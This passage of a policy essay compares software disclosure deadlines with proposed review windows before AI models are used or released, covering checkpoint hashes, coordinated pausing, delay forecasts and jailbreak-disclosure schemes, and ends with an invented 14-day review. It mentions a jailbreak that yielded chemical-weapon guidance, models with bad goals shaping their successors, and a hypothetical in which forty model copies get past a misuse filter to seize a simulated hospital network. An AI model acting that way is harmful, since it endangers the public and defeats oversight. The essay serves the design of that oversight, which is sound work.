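None of the companies in the table appears to have refused outright, and they may never need to, because the plan has no organiser, no contract and no deadline for answering. Curi reports that some people thought peer review unlikely because the leading companies compete so fiercely, and quotes the White House official's complaint that they "haven't agreed on anything". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Musk acknowledged that he and Altman, who had been arguing online and in court, would have to set aside their differences to cooperate.

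The labs have been much more willing to accept reviewers who don't compete with them. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan favouring independent testing and a US-led body, although they disagreed about Washington's role. In September, Altman called the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

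Neutral reviewers also have ties to the labs. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading labs. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR, and one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. The field is small, and most people who can test a frontier model have worked with someone who builds one.

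Reviewers also need money. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, which protects its independence but leaves others paying for work that the labs use. This is similar, on a small scale, to OpenSSL's position before Heartbleed. Under Hassabis's proposal, the industry would instead fund a standards body with federal oversight. Charging every developer would keep any of them from free-riding, but a body that depends on the labs' money might be reluctant to delay their products.

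## Which rules for a review window does the record support?

A review window needs rules for when it starts, how long it runs, what it blocks, what can extend or shorten it, and what happens when it ends. Disclosure deadlines needed the same five rules, and several groups have now proposed their own for AI.

### When the clock starts

Project Zero starts the clock by sending its report, so the vendor can't delay the start. Under the American order, the 30 days count back from a date the developer sets, and if the developer hands the model over late, the reviewer has less time.

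Launch is also a late point at which to start a review. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and that even storing its weights is risky because someone may steal them. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, more than a month before the company's security partners got access to it.

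Anna Wang's proposal, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), deals with both problems. The developer calculates a hash of a checkpoint's weights and files it with an auditor, much as Anthropic does in its ledger of software flaws. Changing one number in the weights gives a different hash, so the filing identifies the exact version under review without revealing anything about it. For X calendar days after the filing, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90.

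This is close to Project Zero's rule, but a hash doesn't show that anyone has begun testing. A developer could file the hash on 1 March and not give the reviewer a working account until 9 March. A review window should start when the developer files the hash or when the reviewer gets a working account, whichever is later.

Developers also change their models constantly, and every new checkpoint needs its own wait. If a lab files a checkpoint every five days and X is 10, its staff can always use a version between 10 and 15 days old. Wang would apply the rule to a family of models once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. The developer makes that judgement first and is penalized if it is wrong, but a lab in a hurry would presumably judge its own improvements too small to trigger the rule.

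There is a good argument for not tying safety checks to releases. Companies already rush their launches, so staff will hurry any check that delays one and do it less well. Most of the risk may also come from internal use, which has usually begun before release, and a company might never release its most capable model. A company could instead report every quarter, or within a month of each release. Evidence about one model would then stand in for evidence about the next, which is reasonable if progress is steady and the company's safeguards would also suffice for anything it might build in the following six months.

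The record supports the complaint that deadlines rush reviewers. Anthropic partly blamed the deadline for what its 24-hour check of Mythos Preview missed. But the alternative, quarterly review, depends on slow progress. If a lab is improving its models twice as fast as before, a six-month safety margin has to cover what used to be a year of change. A quarterly report may also arrive weeks after a lab has published open weights. Reviewing before a launch also gives reviewers some leverage, because the developer badly wants to release the model on that day. It seems best to examine the company on a regular schedule, as METR did at Anthropic, and to keep a shorter test of each model before release.

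### How long it runs

Software disclosure deadlines seem to have helped even though nobody based them on measurements, so an AI review window could also start with a rough number, if everyone knows it in advance. The European minimum of 20 business days is one candidate. miclchen reports that AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, gives the same figure for substantially novel systems.

Project Zero is shortening its deadline in announced steps, while Wang expects to lengthen X because large groups of agents, long tasks and models with memory cause problems that take longer to show. Both can be right, because keeping a software flaw secret gets riskier as more people can rediscover it, while searching a model for problems gets harder as models can do more. Reviewers could test the length of the window by recording the day on which they make each serious finding. The window is too short if they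 are still making serious findings in the last few days. If they make them all in the first week, more time may add little, although reviewers who all miss the same problems would produce that pattern too.

Some companies already use a waiting period as a security measure. Programmers build software from free packages, which their tools download automatically, and attackers sometimes hijack a package and publish a malicious version. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a gate that holds back new releases from two large package collections for seven days. The gate blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and those that Jurković looked at were normal.

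The week-long wait helps only if someone else inspects the new version in the meantime. If every company waited and nobody looked, a malicious package would be just as dangerous on day eight. Anthropic's 14-day wait also doesn't require anyone to run tests. It may slow research, but it won't reveal a dangerous capability unless someone looks for one during those 14 days.

### What it blocks

A disclosure deadline has never stopped a vendor from selling the flawed product. The AI proposals would all block something, but what they would block varies considerably.

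Musk's and Hassabis's plans would delay only a model's release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, tentatively concludes that this may do harm. If a model with bad goals helps to build its successor, the successor may inherit those goals and be too capable to control by the time anyone considers releasing it. Delaying release does not prevent this, and it leaves officials and outside researchers with weaker models than the lab has, so they understand less of what is coming. According to the essay, it would have been better for Anthropic to release Mythos soon after training it. The essay acknowledges that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term and that a public model helps other labs with their own research.

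Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would count the 90 days of Amodei's waiting period only while the public can use the model. Access to a filtered version would count, so a lab could use Mythos for research once Fable, its filtered version, had been public for 90 days. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when used to build its successor. Brinton makes much the same argument in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*.

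The rule would provide the varied use that a small team can't simulate. But it makes the public the testers, and if the model can help with a biological weapon, the lab might not learn this until day 40 of the trial, when the public already has access. Patel would let labs prepare their safeguards before the trial, and a review window could run during that time.

Blocking only release is not enough for a review meant to find dangerous capabilities, since the Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model. Blocking all internal use is too strict, because Anthropic saw the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview only when its staff were using it under monitoring. The rules could let a limited number of staff use the model for work other than AI research in the second half of the window. Wang would allow further training, because a ban would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints and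 would let untried research ideas accumulate, leading to a sudden jump in capabilities later.

Coordinated pausing would block far more. In the scheme that Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), set out, a model that fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities sets off a chain of steps:

1. Its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models, and publishes no related research.
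2. The developer or an auditor notifies the other labs, which do the same with their own similar models.
3. The developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
4. The labs resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

The labs could do this voluntarily, by contract, through a shared auditor or because a law required it. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought a lab should pause if it found a sufficiently dangerous capability. They also report little support for having labs scrutinise one another, which Musk later proposed.

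The closest software parallel to coordinated pausing is the twelve vendors who share ScanView's faulty library and hear about the flaw together. Those vendors can check whether they use the same lines of code. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether two AI models are "similar", and Alaga and Schuett leave open both that definition and the level of danger that would trigger a pause. The software embargo also lets the other vendors keep selling, whereas a single false alarm under coordinated pausing could halt several companies. The antitrust problem is also hardest when companies agree to stop together. The notification step is worth keeping without the automatic pause, because a lab that hears what a rival's model did can test its own within days.

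### What a wait would buy

The published forecasts of delay are about bans on using new models for AI research, so they don't apply to review before release. If a lab keeps a model from customers for two weeks while its own researchers use it, the lab loses sales but its research hardly slows.

| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
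|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from Lifland. The two sets don't conflict, because they measure the delay to different milestones, but they aren't independent evidence either, since both come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI development might accelerate. Lifland's figures for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and each is the middle of a very wide range.

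A small invented example shows why the delay grows with later milestones. Suppose each new model takes 120 units of research. Researchers do one unit a day at first, and each model they are allowed to use doubles their speed. During the 60-day wait for each new model, they keep working with the best model already cleared.

| Model | Finished with no wait | Finished with a 60-day wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
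| First | Day 120 | Day 120 | None |
| Second | Day 180 | Day 210 | 30 days |
| Third | Day 210 | Day 270 | 60 days |
| Fourth | Day 225 | Day 300 | 75 days |
| Fifth | Day 232 | Day 330 | 98 days |

Each generation adds some delay, but usually less than the length of the wait, because the older model is still a useful assistant. Gould and Bostock give the same reason for their small total delays. They think the current proposals would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped slowing down might provide.

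Other measures might have more or less effect than a review window. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, expect a delay of about a year from limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate such a cap as equal to or slightly better than a wait before deployment. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap works immediately and the wait has more effect later.

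The downside of a delay depends partly on who else waits. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, estimates that the American lead over China is several months. A four-month delay would use up much of that lead if Chinese labs continued at full speed, but Westover thinks they would also slow down somewhat because they draw on American progress.

### What extends or shortens it

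A review window needs written exceptions as narrow as Project Zero's, and a company should not grant an exception that benefits itself.

Wang's emergency rule fits that well. If a harmful model is already causing damage and a developer has just trained another that could counter it, the auditor may clear that checkpoint early, for that incident only. A standards body or legislature then confirms or cancels the permission. Project Zero's seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting follows similar reasoning.

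Rules for extending a review window are harder to settle. Johnson reports that Anthropic itself will judge whether its safety progress by January is good enough to end the delay to its next training run. OpenAI's rules have a similar weakness, according to *openai has already ended an internal pause*, a forum post from August 2026. They require a halt at a critical level of cyberattack ability until the company has specified safeguards that meet its own critical standard, which it had not published. The post recommends that companies publish their criteria before deciding, which takes little effort and would let outsiders judge whether the companies followed them.

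Westover distrusts conditions even when outsiders judge whether they have been met. A company can write a long argument that its model is safe, but nobody yet knows what a convincing safety argument for a dangerously capable model would look like. Auditors under pressure to let development continue would probably accept weak arguments. Westover would rather ban AI researchers from using any model made in the last six months in their work.

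A fixed deadline is easier to enforce, and people in software security mostly chose one for that reason. But on day 14 of a search, a reviewer may have only just found something. A fixed minimum period with one automatic extension would allow for late findings and keep most of that ease of enforcement. The extension should require evidence that a second team can check, such as a result it can repeat, so that a rival can't get more time just by expressing concern.

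### Who hears about a finding

Publishing the finding when the window ends would put the developer under some of the pressure that a disclosure deadline puts on a vendor. But a reviewer shouldn't publish everything, because a working jailbreak or an unpatched flaw would help attackers immediately.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) draws on software disclosure to propose a route for such details. Developers and outside researchers would report a worrying capability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to defenders (agencies, AI companies and others able to act on them) before the public heard. In one example, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattack, and the government and AI developers use the same ability to protect critical infrastructure.

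This works best against cyberattacks, because defenders can search for the flaws and patch them. It would do less against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for. The plan also aims to give defenders as much time as possible, which is sensible but risks the long delays that were common before disclosure deadlines. The coordinator should tell every recipient on the first day when the reviewer will publish a summary.

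The scheme in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) covers failures of safeguards after release, and it fits the security record better than any of the others. The researcher is in almost exactly the same position as someone who has found a flaw in shared code, because the jailbreak already works, the developer can usually block it, and it may work on several companies' models.

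Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose starting with steps that each lab can take now: accepting reports all year, publishing how it grades them, sharing data about jailbreaks, and letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade the reports, notify every affected lab and the relevant governments at once under a limited embargo, and publish how long fixes took.

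Barton-Cooper and Gleave give a discouraging account of current practice. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for biological and chemical jailbreaks bind researchers to secrecy, and Anthropic's does so even after a fix. Anthropic has a more open channel for cyberattack jailbreaks. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC.

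### Fourteen days with an invented model

Calder, an invented lab, plans to offer its new model, Calder 5, as a hosted service. A neutral tester runs the review with a second team on call. Rival labs contribute tests but have no direct access to the model.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 days before | The tester gets an earlier checkpoint, sets up its tools and rehearses |
| 0 | Calder files the hash, the tester confirms that its access works, and the clock starts |
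| 1–3 | The tester runs ready-made tests of cyberattack, biology and AI research |
| 4–11 | It searches for jailbreaks and starts long runs with many agents; from day 8, fifty Calder staff use the model under monitoring |
| 12 | A long run produces a serious finding |
| 13 | The second team repeats it |
| 14 | The window ends |

The run that began on day 5 finishes on day 12. Forty copies of the model have worked together to take over a replica of a hospital network with Calder's planned misuse filter switched on. They got in through the caption flaw in ScanView, which nobody had reported. The tester now knows a way past the filter and an unpatched flaw in real hospital software. It tells Calder, the government coordinator and ScanView's vendor the same day, and gives the vendor 30 days.

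Suppose Calder repairs the filter by day 21, the tester finishes checking the repair on day 26, and ScanView's vendor ships a patch on day 37. The rule for day 14 then determines how long the public is exposed.

| Default on day 14 | Model released | Days with the faulty filter | Days before ScanView's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Day 14 | 7 | 23 |
| One 14-day extension | Day 28 | None | 9, with a repaired filter |
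| Publication, and Calder chooses to wait | Day 26 | None | 11, with a repaired filter |
| Publication, and Calder releases anyway | Day 14 | 7 | 23, with attackers alerted |

If the default is release, Calder can block only the prompts the tester used and still launch on time. It has no reason to check whether slightly different prompts also work. Hospitals are not told about the flaw, and for 23 days a customer who gets past the filter can find it.

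An extension gives Calder time to repair the filter and the tester time to check it. Hospitals are still running the faulty program when the model comes out on day 28, but the coordinator has had 16 days to help them block suspicious image files. If the second team had failed to repeat the result on day 13, there would have been no extension, and a false alarm would have caused Calder only a day of worry.

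Under the publication rule, the tester announces on day 14 that Calder 5 took over a simulated hospital network despite its safeguards, but leaves out the prompts and the name of the program. Calder has known since day 12 that the announcement is coming, and it may well postpone the launch so that customers don't read the tester's announcement alongside its own. A lab with less reputation to lose might launch anyway, and attackers would then learn from the announcement what to try.

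Under Wang's rule, a repair that changes the model's hash would start another wait. Adding a filter does not change the hash, because the filter is separate software, but training the model to refuse such requests changes the weights and therefore the hash. Calder would be tempted to choose the filter even if retraining worked better, so the rules should allow a shorter retest for a repair, perhaps the five days in this example.

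If Calder had planned to publish the weights, the filter would hardly matter, since anyone could run the model without it. Waiting until day 37 would address the flaw in ScanView, but not flaws the model later finds in other programs. No fixed waiting period would solve that problem, so Calder should withhold the weights until it can show that the model has lost its ability to find such flaws or that defenders can cope with it.

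For a hosted model, extension and publication work better together than separately. A finding repeated by the second team would extend the review once, by 14 days, and the tester would publish its conclusion on day 28 whatever Calder had done. Calder would gain nothing by working slowly, and a rival trying to obstruct the launch could delay it by at most two weeks, and only if the second team agreed. If the tester found nothing, it would still publish the tests it had run and the hours it had spent, so that readers could judge whether it had searched properly or spent most of the time setting up accounts.
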